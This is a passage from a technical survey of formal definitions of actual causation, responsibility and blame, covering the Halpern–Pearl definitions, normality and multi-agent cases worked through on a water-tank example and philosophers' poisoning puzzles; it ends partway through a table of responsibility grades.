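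Time stamps also create a problem. Suppose that a noise makes Suzy throw slightly late, at time 1.5, but still before Billy. Intuitively, the noise did not cause the bottle to break, but Halpern and Pearl show that it counts as a cause under their 2005 definition. The modified definition gives the same result. Because the bottle was intact at time 1, the investigator may hold it intact at that time, and may also hold Billy's miss fixed. Without the noise, Suzy's rock would then hit at time 1 without breaking the bottle, and nothing would hit it afterwards, so the bottle would not break.

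Halpern and Pearl solve this by excluding settings in which a rock hits the bottle and the bottle does not break. An investigator who works from a detailed log will probably need similar exclusions. Without them, the test could identify a controller as a cause of the flood even if it only delayed another's action by one step.

The tests give these results for the tank, including the case in which A's water arrives first. The NESS column shows the results of applying sufficiency to one equation at a time.

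| | But-for | NESS | Halpern–Pearl 2001 and 2005 | Halpern–Pearl 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1: A opens | no | yes | yes | only jointly with B |
| Version 1: B opens | no | yes | yes | only jointly with A |
| Version 2: A opens | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Version 2: B stands ready | no | no | no | no |
| A's water arrives first: A opens | no | yes | yes | yes |
| A's water arrives first: B opens | no | no | no | no |
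| Any version: C does not halt | yes | yes | yes | yes |

### Omissions

C's inaction is a cause under all four tests, but it is difficult to keep the tests from also counting everyone else who did nothing. Halpern and Pearl imagine a patient whose doctor forgets to treat him on Monday. The doctor's omission is a cause of the patient still being sick on Tuesday. If the hospital has 99 other doctors and the model has a variable for each, their omissions are causes too. The same difficulty arises in Sarah McGrath's well-known example, in which Billy promised to water a plant but neither he nor Vladimir Putin watered it.

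Halpern and Pearl would leave Putin out of the model, or exclude the setting in which he waters the plant, because nobody would take that possibility seriously. They are less sure about the owner's sister, who has the same role in the equations as Billy. She has a key to the house and came by to check on things, but had not promised to water anything.

Philosophers disagree about such cases even when they agree on all the facts. Halpern and Hitchcock distinguish four positions: omissions are never causes; they are genuine causes; they have a secondary causal status; or they are causes only if the agent was supposed to act. McGrath holds the last view, which is probably the closest to what an accident investigator would want. On that view, C caused the overflow only if stopping the flow was C's job.

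It is also unsafe to assume that whatever caused an omission caused the omission's effects. In another of Halpern and Pearl's cases, one dose of a medicine cures and two doses kill. Monday's doctor treats the patient, so Tuesday's doctor does not. Monday's treatment causes Tuesday's omission, and Tuesday's omission causes the patient to be alive on Wednesday. But Monday's treatment does not cause him to be alive, because the disease was never fatal. An investigator who has proved that A influenced B and that B caused the harm still has to test whether A caused the harm.

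### Same equations, different intuitions

The main objection to all of these definitions is that people can judge two cases differently even when the cases have identical equations. One example is Christopher Hitchcock's "bogus prevention" case, based on one by Eric Hiddleston. An assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee. A bodyguard, unaware of this, adds an antidote. The victim drinks the coffee and survives. Most people deny that the antidote caused the survival, since there was no poison.

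The victim survives if there is no poison or an antidote, just as the tank overflows if A's or B's valve is open and C does nothing. Both conditions hold here, just as both valves were open in version 1. The antidote is therefore a cause of survival under the 2001 and 2005 definitions, and part of a joint cause with the assassin's change of heart under the modified definition. Halpern finds this not so unreasonable, but accepts that intuitions may differ.

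Early preemption also has a counterpart, which Ned Hall calls a short circuit. In Hitchcock's version, two bodyguards want to look like heroes. The first puts an antidote in the victim's drink, and the second adds poison only once the antidote is in. The victim survives. If the investigator holds the poison fixed and removes the antidote, the victim dies, so the antidote is a cause of survival under all three definitions. Most people disagree, because without the antidote there would have been no poison. The equations are the same as those of version 2, in which most people would presumably say that A did flood the tank. A definition that uses only the equations therefore cannot agree with both judgments.

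In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) replies that people also consider what is normal, and Halpern and Hitchcock later develop this reply in more detail. "Normal" covers both what usually happens and what ought to happen under laws, policies, morals or the proper working of a machine. Halpern and Hitchcock add to the model an ordering of possible situations by normality, in which some pairs may be impossible to compare. They then add to AC2(a) the condition that the witness situation must be at least as normal as what actually happened.

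This gives the popular answer in both poisoning cases. In the two bodyguards case, the witness is a situation in which the second bodyguard adds poison without waiting for the antidote, contrary to their plan. That is less normal than what happened, so it does not count. In the bogus prevention case, the witness contains poison and no antidote. Poison is abnormal and the absence of an antidote is normal, so the witness is arguably not comparable in normality with what happened, and does not count either.

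Whether C's inaction is a cause now depends on C's duties. If the procedures required C to halt the flow, a situation in which C halts it is more normal than the actual one, so C's inaction is a cause. If C was a visitor who happened to stand near the switch, C's inaction may not be a cause.

A's status as a cause in version 2 becomes less certain. In the witness, both valves are shut, although B's policy was to open. Halpern and Hitchcock assume that agents and objects normally follow their equations unless there is reason to think otherwise, so B's inaction in the witness is abnormal. If A was allowed to open its valve, the witness is less normal than what happened, and A is no longer a cause. If A broke a rule by opening it, the witness is more normal in A's behavior but less normal in B's, and the investigator has to argue that A's breach matters more. Only a judgment about norms can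 separate version 2 from the two bodyguards, so A's status has to depend on one.

Halpern and Hitchcock acknowledge that critics may worry that causation would become subjective, socially constructed, value-laden, context-dependent, and vague. They accept that actual causation has all of these features but deny that this is a fault. In their view, the equations are the objective part, and anyone who makes a claim about what is normal can be asked to defend it, as a lawyer would be in court.

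They also cite experiments in which people were more likely to call an action a cause if it was immoral or broke a policy. These results support normality as a description of how people judge. Normality is more troubling as advice to investigators, because other experiments they cite found that people were more likely to say that someone caused a bad outcome if they had a low opinion of that person. An investigator who relies on norms should write them down before applying them. Even then, the causal finding will depend partly on who ought to have done what, which is a question many people want the finding to help settle.

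A more practical problem is the work of ranking every possible situation, since ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024 situations. *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013) argues that most of the ranking can follow from the causal model and a few default rules. In its examples, which have eight possible situations each, the modeller has to add only a few values.

The 2015 restriction is still needed even when normality is taken into account. Suppose an engineer switches a train from the left track to the right, the tracks rejoin further on, and both are blocked. Under the 2005 definition, throwing the switch is a cause of the train's failure to arrive, because the train would have arrived by the left track if that track had been clear. The normality ordering does not exclude this contingency, since a clear track is more normal than a blocked one. The modified definition excludes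 it because the left track was in fact blocked.

### Rival definitions

Several rival definitions also use the but-for test under a contingency, but differ over which contingencies to permit. Hitchcock's 2001 definition follows a single causal path from the action to the outcome and holds everything off that path fixed. This fails if one button opens both valves. Pressing the button is plainly a cause, but to test the path through A's valve, the investigator must keep B's valve open, so the outcome occurs whether or not the button is pressed. The same happens when testing the path through B's valve.

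Hall considered a definition that requires everything on the path to keep its actual value under the contingency. Suppose a flow meter in version 1 counts the open valves, and the tank overflows if the count is at least 1. To show that A's action was a cause, the investigator would have to imagine B's valve shut, but that changes the count from 2 to 1, so under this definition neither valve is a cause of the overflow. Halpern makes this argument using the example of a voting machine and concludes that only the outcome should have to stay the same.

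Sander Beckers has developed the most sustained alternative. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) traces it from earlier work with Joost Vennekens, which combined dependence with the idea that a cause produces its effect, to definitions based on NESS. In *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025), Beckers starts from the purpose of causal claims, namely communicating and learning a causal model. He no longer uses the standard method of testing definitions against intuitions about examples, which he considers often subjective. His new definition also covers models in which the same causes can have different effects. It gives nearly the same results as his previous definition, which is mildly reassuring because he reached them by a different route.

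Another group of researchers doubts that structural equations suit agents that act over time. They use the situation calculus, a logic that represents an episode as a sequence of actions. *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (2024) argues that structural-equation models have limited expressiveness, and that even Beckers's nondeterministic models leave it unclear how to represent various aspects of action and change. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) offers two definitions of cause for systems that combine separate actions with continuous change, such as a tank whose valves are opened and whose water level then rises. To handle preemption, it considers what would happen without both the cause and the actions that the cause preempted. In version 2, that would mean removing both A's opening and the opening that B would otherwise have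 carried out, which leaves the tank dry.

By contrast, *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) states the modified definition so abstractly that it also applies to Lewis's possible worlds. It lets the user choose which witnesses are permitted. This seems to reflect the field, where researchers disagree largely about what an investigator may hold fixed.

Recent work has not settled on one of the three Halpern–Pearl definitions either. Two of the 2026 papers, on neural networks and on probabilistic explanation, use the modified version. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026), which is about the diagrams engineers use to analyse how systems fail, presents all three.

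For the tank, the choice among the Halpern–Pearl definitions matters only in version 1, where it determines whether A and B are two causes or one joint cause. An investigator can state both the definition used and the witness. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) makes the witness part of the causal claim, treating a cause as contingent on a context held at its actual values. In version 2, the finding would be that "A's opening caused the overflow, given that B's valve stayed shut," so A's lawyer would know exactly what to dispute.

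## When agents react to one another's earlier actions

The finding that A's opening caused the overflow "given that B's valve stayed shut" is open to the objection that B's valve stayed shut only because A's was open. The witness therefore combines a changed action by A with B's recorded action, which B would not have taken if A's valve had been shut.

The same difficulty arises whenever agents can observe one another. In a Dec-POMDP, an agent's action depends on its information state, which depends on what happened earlier. If an investigator changes one early action, later agents see something different and may no longer take the actions in the record. The but-for test lets all of them react, while the modified Halpern–Pearl definition lets the investigator hold any of their actions at its recorded value. Triantafyllou and colleagues argue that an investigator can identify the wrong causes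 with either approach, and they give a poisoning example against each.

### An assassin who checks the water

A victim will dine at time t. An assassin can reach the table twice before then, at t−2 and t−1, and each time he can poison the water or leave it alone. His policy is to poison it unless it already contains poison. He poisons it at t−2, leaves it alone at t−1, and the victim dies.

The first poisoning fails the but-for test by itself. Without it, the assassin would have found clean water at t−1 and poisoned it then. The victim lives only if the investigator sets both actions to "leave alone". The but-for test, applied to sets of actions, therefore gives a joint cause of death made up of poisoning the water at t−2 and the harmless act of leaving it alone at t−1.

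Triantafyllou and colleagues object that the second action in this set is the wrong one to change. The assassin left the water alone at t−1, so the investigator has to prevent the poisoning that the assassin would have carried out if he had found the water clean.

They propose a condition called Counterfactual Eligibility to exclude such actions. An action can be part of a cause only if the agent has the same information state in the witness situation as in the episode. In the episode, the assassin knows at t−1 that the water contains poison, but in the witness situation the water contains none, so leaving the water alone is not eligible. The first poisoning is eligible because nothing before it differs between the two situations.

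The modified Halpern–Pearl definition gives a sensible result here. If the investigator holds the second action at "leave alone" and removes the first poisoning, the victim lives. The first poisoning is therefore a cause by itself, just as A's opening was in version 2 of the tank.

### A bodyguard whom the assassin is watching

In the second example, a bodyguard suspects a poisoning and has one dose of antidote. At t−2 he can put it in the victim's water or wine. At t−1 an assassin puts poison in one of the two. The antidote works only if it is in the same liquid as the poison. The assassin sees where the antidote goes, and his policy is to poison the other liquid. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin chooses the wine, and the victim dies.

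| Antidote | Poison | Victim | How this combination arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | wine | dies | this is what happened |
| wine | water | dies | the bodyguard chooses the wine and the assassin reacts |
| water | water | lives | the assassin chooses the water |
| wine | wine | lives | the bodyguard chooses the wine and the investigator holds the poison in the wine |

The assassin's action is a cause under both the but-for test and the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, because the victim would have lived if the assassin had poisoned the water. The bodyguard's action fails the but-for test, because the assassin would have reacted to a different action and the victim would still have died. But the modified definition allows the case in the last row of the table, so putting the antidote in the water also counts as a cause of death. The two older Halpern–Pearl definitions give the same result.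 Triantafyllou and colleagues find this counterintuitive because the bodyguard had no control over whether the victim died.

They trace the problem to the minimality clause, AC3, which removes unnecessary actions from the cause but not from the contingency. Their second condition, Actual Cause-Witness Minimality, applies to the actions in both taken together. It requires that no smaller set of those actions can be split into a cause and a contingency. The bodyguard's witness consists of his own action and the assassin's. The assassin's action is a cause without any contingency, so the bodyguard's witness fails the condition.

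Triantafyllou and colleagues also argue that appealing to normality does not help. The assassin wants to kill and can see the antidote, so a situation in which both substances end up in the same liquid is less normal than what happened. This excludes both the bodyguard's witness and the assassin's, which leaves the death without a cause. But the argument depends on giving the assassin only two options. If he could also have kept the poison in his pocket, an investigator could argue that doing so would have been more normal on moral grounds. The assassin's action would then be a cause and the bodyguard's would not, which is the result they want.

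*Why so? or Why no?* (Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues, 2009) discusses an earlier example with the same structure, a game by McDermott in which a third player receives a shock if two others set their switches to the same position. The first player wants to prevent the shock and moves his switch to the right. The second wants to cause it, so he watches the first player and copies his move. If we relabel the positions, the equations are the same as those of the watched bodyguard. Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, the first player's move is again a cause of the shock, although the shock would have come whatever he did.

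Meliou and colleagues reject that result too, but they avoid it by allowing only a model's input variables as causes. This suits the database queries they have in mind but is less suitable for agents, because the second player's move depends on the first player's and so could not be a cause either, unless the modeller gave it its own input.

### Dividing a but-for set into cause and contingency

The definition that Triantafyllou and colleagues propose starts from the but-for test on sets of actions and then sorts each set by information state. Actions A = a are an actual cause of outcome φ, under the contingency W = w′, if:

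- **AC1:** the recorded actions in A and W together form a but-for cause, so that φ does not occur if the investigator sets A to some a′ and W to w′, and no smaller set of actions would be enough;
- **AC2:** for every action in A, the agent's information state is the same in this changed situation as in the episode;
- **AC3:** for every action in W, the agent's information state is different.

AC2 guarantees Counterfactual Eligibility, and AC1 guarantees minimality over cause and contingency together. In the example of the assassin who checks the water, the but-for set contains both of his actions. His information state is unchanged at t−2 but different at t−1, so the first poisoning is the cause and the later restraint is the contingency. In the example of the watched bodyguard, the assassin's action alone is a but-for set. No minimal set contains the bodyguard's action, so that action is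 not a cause.

One argument for requiring unchanged information states for the contingency is that only what actually happened should matter. Triantafyllou and colleagues reject this requirement and think the principle should apply only to causes. Adding the requirement to the modified Halpern–Pearl definition would leave the death in the first example without a cause, because the investigator could no longer hold the assassin's restraint fixed.

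As a result, contingencies can again set variables to values that never occurred, which Halpern ruled out in 2015 because of cases like the lamp with three switches. In the lamp case, minimality prevents the third switch from being counted as a cause. Moving either of the two matching switches alone turns the lamp off, so no minimal set contains the third.

In version 2 of the tank, shutting A's valve and keeping B's shut prevents the overflow, and neither change is enough alone, so "A opens" and "B waits" form a but-for set. A moves first and its information state stays the same, while B's changes from "A's valve is open" to "A's valve is shut". A's opening is therefore the cause and B's waiting is the contingency. This agrees with the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, but it also partly answers A's lawyer, because the definition explicitly treats B's waiting as something that would have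 had to differ from what B's policy required.

In version 1, neither controller reacts to the other, so both information states stay the same and the two openings are a joint cause.

The definition has more trouble when both controllers open without seeing each other and A's water fills the tank first. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition can distinguish the two openings if the model records whose water filled the tank. Triantafyllou and colleagues allow only actions as causes and contingencies, so a variable for whose water arrived, which is not an action and has no information state, cannot serve as either. The two openings are again a joint cause, even though B's water had no effect. Suzy's and Billy's throws would also be a joint cause if neither child reacted to the other. This is awkward for *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable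 MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023), which adopts the definition and introduces the problem of responsibility with that story.

The definition also does not resolve one of the old puzzles, in which a bodyguard adds an antidote and a second man adds poison only because the antidote is there. Triantafyllou and colleagues begin their paper with a version of this case, as an example of a counterintuitive result from the Halpern–Pearl definitions, but their own definition gives the same result. Removing the antidote and keeping the poison kills the victim, and neither change is enough alone. The bodyguard's information state is unchanged and the second man's is not, so adding the antidote is a cause of survival. Triantafyllou and colleagues note that one can extend their definition with normality, which would be necessary to avoid this result.

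The table compares the three approaches. "Jointly" means that the action is only part of a cause.

| | But-for test on sets of actions | Modified Halpern–Pearl | Definition with information states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1: A opens | jointly with B | jointly with B | jointly with B |
| Version 2: A opens | jointly with B's waiting | yes | yes |
| Version 2: B waits | jointly with A | no | no |
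| A's water arrives first: A opens | jointly with B | yes | jointly with B |
| A's water arrives first: B opens | jointly with A | no | jointly with A |
| Assassin checks the water: first poisoning | jointly with later restraint | yes | yes |
| Watched bodyguard: antidote in the water | no | yes | no |
| Poison added because of the antidote: antidote, as a cause of survival | jointly with the poison | yes | yes |

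### How often the definitions disagree in a card game

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested whether such cases are common using a team version of Goofspiel, a bidding game, in which two agents play against two opponents. Each player starts with cards numbered from 1 to N. In every round, a prize card is turned up, the players each reveal one card at the same time, and the team with the higher total wins the value of the prize. The outcome to explain is the agents' failure to win.

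The first agent matches the prize whenever it can. The second plays its highest card if the prize is large compared with the cards in its hand, and its lowest card otherwise. Each agent's information state consists of its remaining cards, the current prize, and whether its team is ahead. The opponents choose partly at random. Triantafyllou and colleagues give the investigator full knowledge of the noise and of everyone's policy, and search every alternative that changes or fixes at most four actions in total.

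In one five-card game, the prizes came up in the order 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, all four agents played the card equal to each prize, and the result was a 0–0 draw. Under the new definition, even this draw has 19 pairs of a cause and a witness. For example, the first agent's opening 5 is a cause because, if it had opened with a 1 or a 2, its team would have lost the first prize but won the game by a point. The second agent's opening 5 is also a cause, but only under a contingency, such as holding its second card at the 4 it actually played.

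The but-for test finds the same 19 sets of changes in this game and groups them into 12 causes. The new definition groups them into nine causes because it moves some actions into contingencies. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition finds 13 pairs and seven causes.

The main experiment covered games with four to eight cards, with 50 games of each size. With six cards, the two agents take 12 actions between them. In at least half of those games, the modified definition violated Counterfactual Eligibility for two or more of these actions by making them part of a cause, and the but-for test did so for three or more. The modified definition also frequently violated the minimality condition. The games mostly had at least 13 causes under this definition, and typically four or more of them failed the condition. Removing unnecessary actions from the contingencies alone reduced these violations considerably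 but did not eliminate them.

Triantafyllou and colleagues then corrected the lists of causes and recalculated each agent's degree of responsibility, using Chockler and Halpern's measure and several weighted measures of their own. The largest total change in any game ranged from 50 to 112 percent, depending on the measure. Each total adds the changes for two agents, so the maximum possible is 200 percent. Triantafyllou and colleagues chose the largest change to show how unfair a result could be, so these figures do not describe a typical game. On Chockler and Halpern's measure, correcting for minimality changed the result in only one of 250 games, although the same measure was the most sensitive to violations of Counterfactual Eligibility.

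Calling a result a "violation" also assumes that the two conditions are right. The new definition satisfies both by construction, so it could not have violated either in the experiment. The experiment does show that the definitions often disagree when agents react to one another, even in a small game with simple policies, and that the disagreement can matter a great deal for responsibility.

### What belongs in an information state

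Under the new definition, whether an action is part of a cause or part of a contingency can depend on what the modeller includes in the agent's information state. Suppose that in version 1 B has a sensor on A's valve, but its policy is to open its own valve regardless of the reading. If the reading is part of B's information state, shutting A's valve changes that state. B's opening then moves into the contingency, and A becomes the only controller whose action was a cause, even though B would have opened its valve whatever A did.

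An information state is supposed to contain what the agent's policy uses, so a modeller could reasonably leave this reading out. That is easy to do if B's program is ten lines long, but a controller that learned its policy from data may respond slightly to every reading, and the modeller must then decide how slight a response to ignore.

Memory has a similar effect. Suppose C has to halt the flow at two successive steps to save the tank, but halts it at neither. If C remembers its own actions, halting at the first step changes its information state at the second, so only the first omission is a cause and the second belongs to the contingency. If C has no memory and its alarm reads the same either way, both omissions are parts of the cause. Likewise, none of the nine causes in the five-card game contains two actions by the same player, because playing a different card changes the player's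 hand and therefore the player's later information states.

A better test might be whether the agent would have *acted* differently in the changed situation. B would have opened its valve anyway, so its opening would remain part of the cause. If C would have ignored the alarm at the second step even after halting at the first, both of its omissions would count. The assassin who checked the water would have acted differently at t−1, so his restraint would still be a contingency. This test would need to be tried on harder cases, but it would not depend on sensors that nobody used.

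### Whether a lack of control is a good reason

Triantafyllou and colleagues say the bodyguard's action was not a cause because he had no control over the outcome. Controller A had no control in version 2 either, because B was ready to open. But A's opening is a cause under their definition, and most people would probably agree.

Under the definition, the two cases differ in whether the second agent could have prevented the harm alone. The assassin could have done so by choosing the water, but B could not because A's valve was already open when B's turn came. This difference may be a good reason to treat the bodyguard and controller A differently, but Triantafyllou and colleagues give a different reason.

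Lack of control seems more relevant to responsibility than to causation. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) calls an agent responsible only if it had an action that would have prevented the harm whatever the others did. Neither the bodyguard nor controller A had such an action, so neither would be responsible in this sense, even if one of them caused the harm.

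Restricting the permitted witnesses would not distinguish the two cases either. Under the general definition in *Causality Without Causal Models*, a user could exclude as witnesses all situations in which another agent departs from its policy. Neither the bodyguard's action nor A's opening would then be a cause.

The verdict on the bodyguard also depends on how precisely the investigator describes the outcome. If the outcome is "the victim died", the bodyguard's choice made no difference once the assassin reacted. If it is "the victim died of poisoned wine", his choice passes the but-for test, because the assassin would otherwise have poisoned the water. People who feel that the bodyguard had something to do with the death may be thinking of the second outcome.

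### When the policies or the noise are unknown

An investigator rarely has the complete knowledge that the definition assumes, but sometimes this matters little. In version 2, for example, A's opening is a cause even if the investigator cannot tell from the log whether B was ready or switched off. If B was switched off, A's opening passes the but-for test without any contingency, and if B was ready, it is a cause under the contingency that B waits.

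In the bodyguard's case, the answer depends on what the assassin saw. If he did not see the antidote and picked the wine by chance, he would have picked it wherever the antidote was. Putting the antidote in the wine would then have saved the victim, so the bodyguard's choice is a cause on every definition discussed here.

Triantafyllou and Radanovic deal with unknown noise by sampling many contexts consistent with the record, looking for causes in each, and averaging the agents' degrees of responsibility. If the record leaves a 30 percent chance that the assassin missed the antidote, the bodyguard's choice will be a cause in about three samples out of ten. They report that if the record contains too little information about the noise, a good approximation may be impossible even with unlimited computing time. Their method also takes the agents' policies as given, so a wrong policy would distort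 every sample in the same way.

The modified Halpern–Pearl definition is still used despite these objections. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* adopts it because it is conceptually clear and makes checking a candidate cause computationally easier than the original definition does.

### Testing strategies instead of actions

Another way to deal with reactions is to hold the agents' strategies fixed instead of their recorded actions. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, do this by adapting the NESS test to strategies, which give the probability of each action in each state. An agent bears responsibility for an outcome if some group of other agents, possibly empty, has strategies that guarantee the outcome together with the agent's own strategy but not without it. The guarantee must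 hold whatever the remaining agents do, while the agent and the group react according to their strategies.

In the watched bodyguard example, this gives the result that Triantafyllou and colleagues wanted. The assassin is responsible because his strategy of poisoning whichever liquid has no antidote guarantees the death by itself. The bodyguard is not responsible, since the bodyguard's strategy does not guarantee the death alone and is not needed alongside the assassin's.

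The result is different in version 2 of the tank. C's strategy of never halting the flow does not guarantee an overflow, because both valves might stay shut. Adding A's strategy of opening its valve does guarantee one, so A is responsible. But adding B's strategy to C's also guarantees an overflow, since B opens its valve whenever A does not. B is therefore responsible too, although its valve never moved and its readiness to open it is not a cause under any of the Halpern–Pearl definitions. This result is useful to an engineer deciding whether to keep the backup rule, but an investigator who has to say which valve flooded the tank still needs a test based on what the agents actually did.

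## Grading responsibility and blame for one outcome

A list of causes does not show whether one agent contributed more than another. In version 1 of the tank, C could have prevented the overflow alone, while neither A nor B could. Most attempts to quantify such differences start from Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, which is based on how much else would have had to change before the outcome depended on the action in question.

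### Counting the changes

An action that was not a cause under the original Halpern–Pearl definition has a degree of responsibility of 0. If it was a cause, let k be the smallest number of other variables that the investigator must move from their actual values to reach a contingency in which the outcome depends on the action. The degree of responsibility is then

1 / (k + 1)

If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, any of the six could have reversed the result alone by switching, so k = 0 and each has a grade of 1. If the result is 11–0, five other voters must switch before a given voter's vote becomes decisive, so k = 5 and each voter's grade is 1/6. With a result of 1001–0, each voter's grade is 1/501.

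In version 1 of the tank, the overflow depends on A's action once the investigator imagines B's valve shut. That is one change, so A's grade is 1/2, and so is B's. C's inaction passes the but-for test without any change, so C's grade is 1.

These three grades add up to 2. The six grades in the 6–5 election add up to 6, and the eleven in the 11–0 election add up to about 1.83. The grades need not add up to 1 because the formula measures how far each action was from deciding the outcome, and several actions can each be decisive. Someone who has to split a repair bill needs a rule that allocates shares of the total instead.

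Low grades are useful to engineers because they indicate redundancy. If a system meets its specification in three separate ways, each has a grade of 1/3, and Chockler and Halpern infer that the system can survive two simultaneous failures. A component with a grade of 1 is a single point of failure.

The grade also depends on which contingencies the investigator allows. In version 2, if the investigator may hold B's valve shut, k = 0 and A's grade is 1. If the investigator excludes that situation because B was ready to open, B's readiness must change instead, so k = 1 and A's grade is 1/2. Chockler and Halpern get the same two grades for Suzy, depending on whether the investigator may suppose that Billy's accurate throw misses the bottle.

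### Grading what the agent expected

The degree of responsibility relies on facts that the agents may not have known. The degree of blame averages it over the situations s that the agent thought possible:

degree of blame = Σ Pr(s) × (degree of responsibility in s)

In their example, ten excellent marksmen fire at a prisoner. One rifle holds live bullets and the rest hold blanks, and none of the marksmen knows who has the live bullets. The marksman who has them has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the other nine have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

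If the marksman with the live bullets had been certain that he was firing blanks, his degree of responsibility would still be 1, but his degree of blame would be 0. Blame therefore depends heavily on whose probabilities the investigator uses. Chockler and Halpern imagine a doctor whose patient dies because a drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor did not know this, so the blame is 0 relative to the doctor's own beliefs. A lawyer will argue that the medical literature describes the danger and that the doctor should have checked the patient's blood pressure. Relative to what the doctor would then have believed, the blame is high. One could also use what the doctor believes after the death. Chockler and Halpern say that different legal theories have treated each of these three sets of beliefs as relevant.

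### The cost of acting otherwise

Neither measure considers what a different action would have cost the agent. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, include this cost in a degree of blameworthiness. They first ask how much more likely action a made the outcome than an alternative a′ would have:

δ(a, a′) = max(0, Pr(outcome if a) − Pr(outcome if a′))

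They then reduce the result if the alternative was more expensive. With c for expected cost and N for a number larger than any of the costs, blameworthiness relative to a′ is

δ(a, a′) × [N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)] / N

The agent's degree of blameworthiness is the highest value that any alternative gives.

Suppose C should have expected an overflow with probability 0.9 if it did nothing and 0 if it halted the flow. If halting costs 40 more than doing nothing and N is 100, C's blameworthiness is 0.9 × 60/100 = 0.54. If N is 400, it is 0.81. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that the choice of N is somewhat subjective. They need the cost term for cases like Bob's, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Bob's choice determined whether Tom died, but few people would blame him.

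Blameworthiness also applies to one outcome at a time. Suppose six people will die if nobody pulls a lever, and pulling it reduces the sixth person's risk of death to 0.2 but cannot help the other five. If pulling the lever has no drawbacks, a bystander who does nothing has a blameworthiness of 0.8 for the sixth death and 0 for the other five.

The formula has trouble with overdetermination because it compares probabilities without using contingencies. If A is certain that B will open its valve and that C will do nothing, A's degree of blame in version 1 is 1/2, but its blameworthiness is 0. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, describe 100 fishermen who share a lake where the fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each expects ten others to overfish, so each overfishes too and has a blameworthiness close to 0. Friedenberg and Halpern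 consider this unsatisfactory and grade the group first and then its members. The degree of blame can be almost as low. It is 1/91 for a fisherman who was certain that all the others would overfish, because 90 of them would have to stop before his own choice mattered.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept a similar result in a well-known case from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Jones poisons Smith. If he had not, Black would have tried to persuade him to shoot Smith. If Black was certain to succeed, Jones's blameworthiness is 0, although he caused the death and meant to. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reply that such certainty is unrealistic. But even if Black had a 90 percent chance, Jones's blameworthiness would be only 0.1, which seems far too low for a deliberate poisoner. Blameworthiness is only one of three components of moral responsibility in their account, and the other two, causation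 and intention, both count against Jones.

### What the agent intended

On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, an agent intended an action if it had at least one alternative and expected none of them to be better. Whether it intended an *outcome* depends, roughly, on whether it would still have acted if that outcome had been settled in advance. Let EU stand for expected utility. An agent that did a intended to affect an outcome if the outcome belongs to some minimal set O for which

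EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, with O fixed as a would have left it)

for at least one alternative a′ that the investigator uses for comparison, often doing nothing.

Suppose A opened its valve to supply the plant with water and foresaw the overflow. A did not intend the overflow, because it would still have wanted the water even if the overflow were going to happen anyway. Suppose instead that A's only aim was to flood the basement. A would then have had no reason to open the valve if the overflow were going to happen anyway, so in this case it did intend the overflow.

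The definition uses a set of outcomes because an agent can have two sufficient motives. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, Louis plants a bomb that will kill two people, and he would plant it to kill either one alone. He would still plant it if one of them were going to die anyway, but not if both were, so he intended both deaths. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also require the intended result to be the best one that the agent thought possible. A surgeon whose patient dies in a risky operation intended to affect whether the patient lived, but did not intend the death.

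The choice of variables can change the verdict about intention, as it can for causation. In the "loop" version of the trolley problem, someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a side track, where it hits one man and stops before it can kill five others. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the person who diverted the trolley intended only the hit. If one variable covers both, that person intended the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think a single variable is right for someone who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him.

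### An agent that would have done it again

Triantafyllou and colleagues, who grade agents instead of actions, start from a version of Chockler and Halpern's measure in which an agent's grade is the largest value of

m / n

over all pairs of a cause and a contingency. Here n is the number of actions in the cause and contingency together, and m is the number of the agent's own actions in the cause. Unlike the 1/(k + 1) formula, this version counts actions in the contingency even if they keep their recorded values. In version 2, the cause is A's opening and the contingency is B's waiting, so A's grade is 1/2.

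This has the odd result that the assassin gets a lower grade for being more determined to kill. He would have poisoned the water again at t−1 if he had found it clean, so not poisoning it then counts as a contingency, and his grade is 1/2. His grade would have been 1 if his policy had been to poison the water at t−2 and never again.

An agent's memory can have the same effect. When C twice fails to halt the flow, its grade is 2/2 if it does not remember its own actions and 1/2 if it does, because the second omission then becomes part of the contingency.

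Triantafyllou and colleagues remove this advantage by leaving the agent's own actions in the contingency out of the count. For each pair c, let n_c be the number of actions in the cause and contingency, minus the agent's own actions in the contingency. The agent's degree of responsibility is a weighted average:

Σ b_c (m_c / n_c) / Σ b_c

For the repeat poisoner, n_c = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so his grade is 1 under either policy. Somebody else's readiness to act still lowers an agent's grade. In version 2, the fraction for A's opening remains 1/2 because B was the one waiting.

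The average also addresses another objection, which Triantafyllou and colleagues take from Christel Baier and others. Chockler and Halpern's measure uses only the pair that gives the agent its highest grade, so it ignores how many causes the agent took part in. In the average, the weights b_c determine what counts. Triantafyllou and colleagues try four sets of weights, which they call AC, ACCS, ACW and ACW-I. The table shows the grades each set gives for the five-card game of team Goofspiel that ended in a 0–0 draw, calculated from their list of 19 cause-witness pairs.

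| Method | What it counts | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chockler–Halpern | only the pair with the agent's highest grade | 1 | 0.5 |
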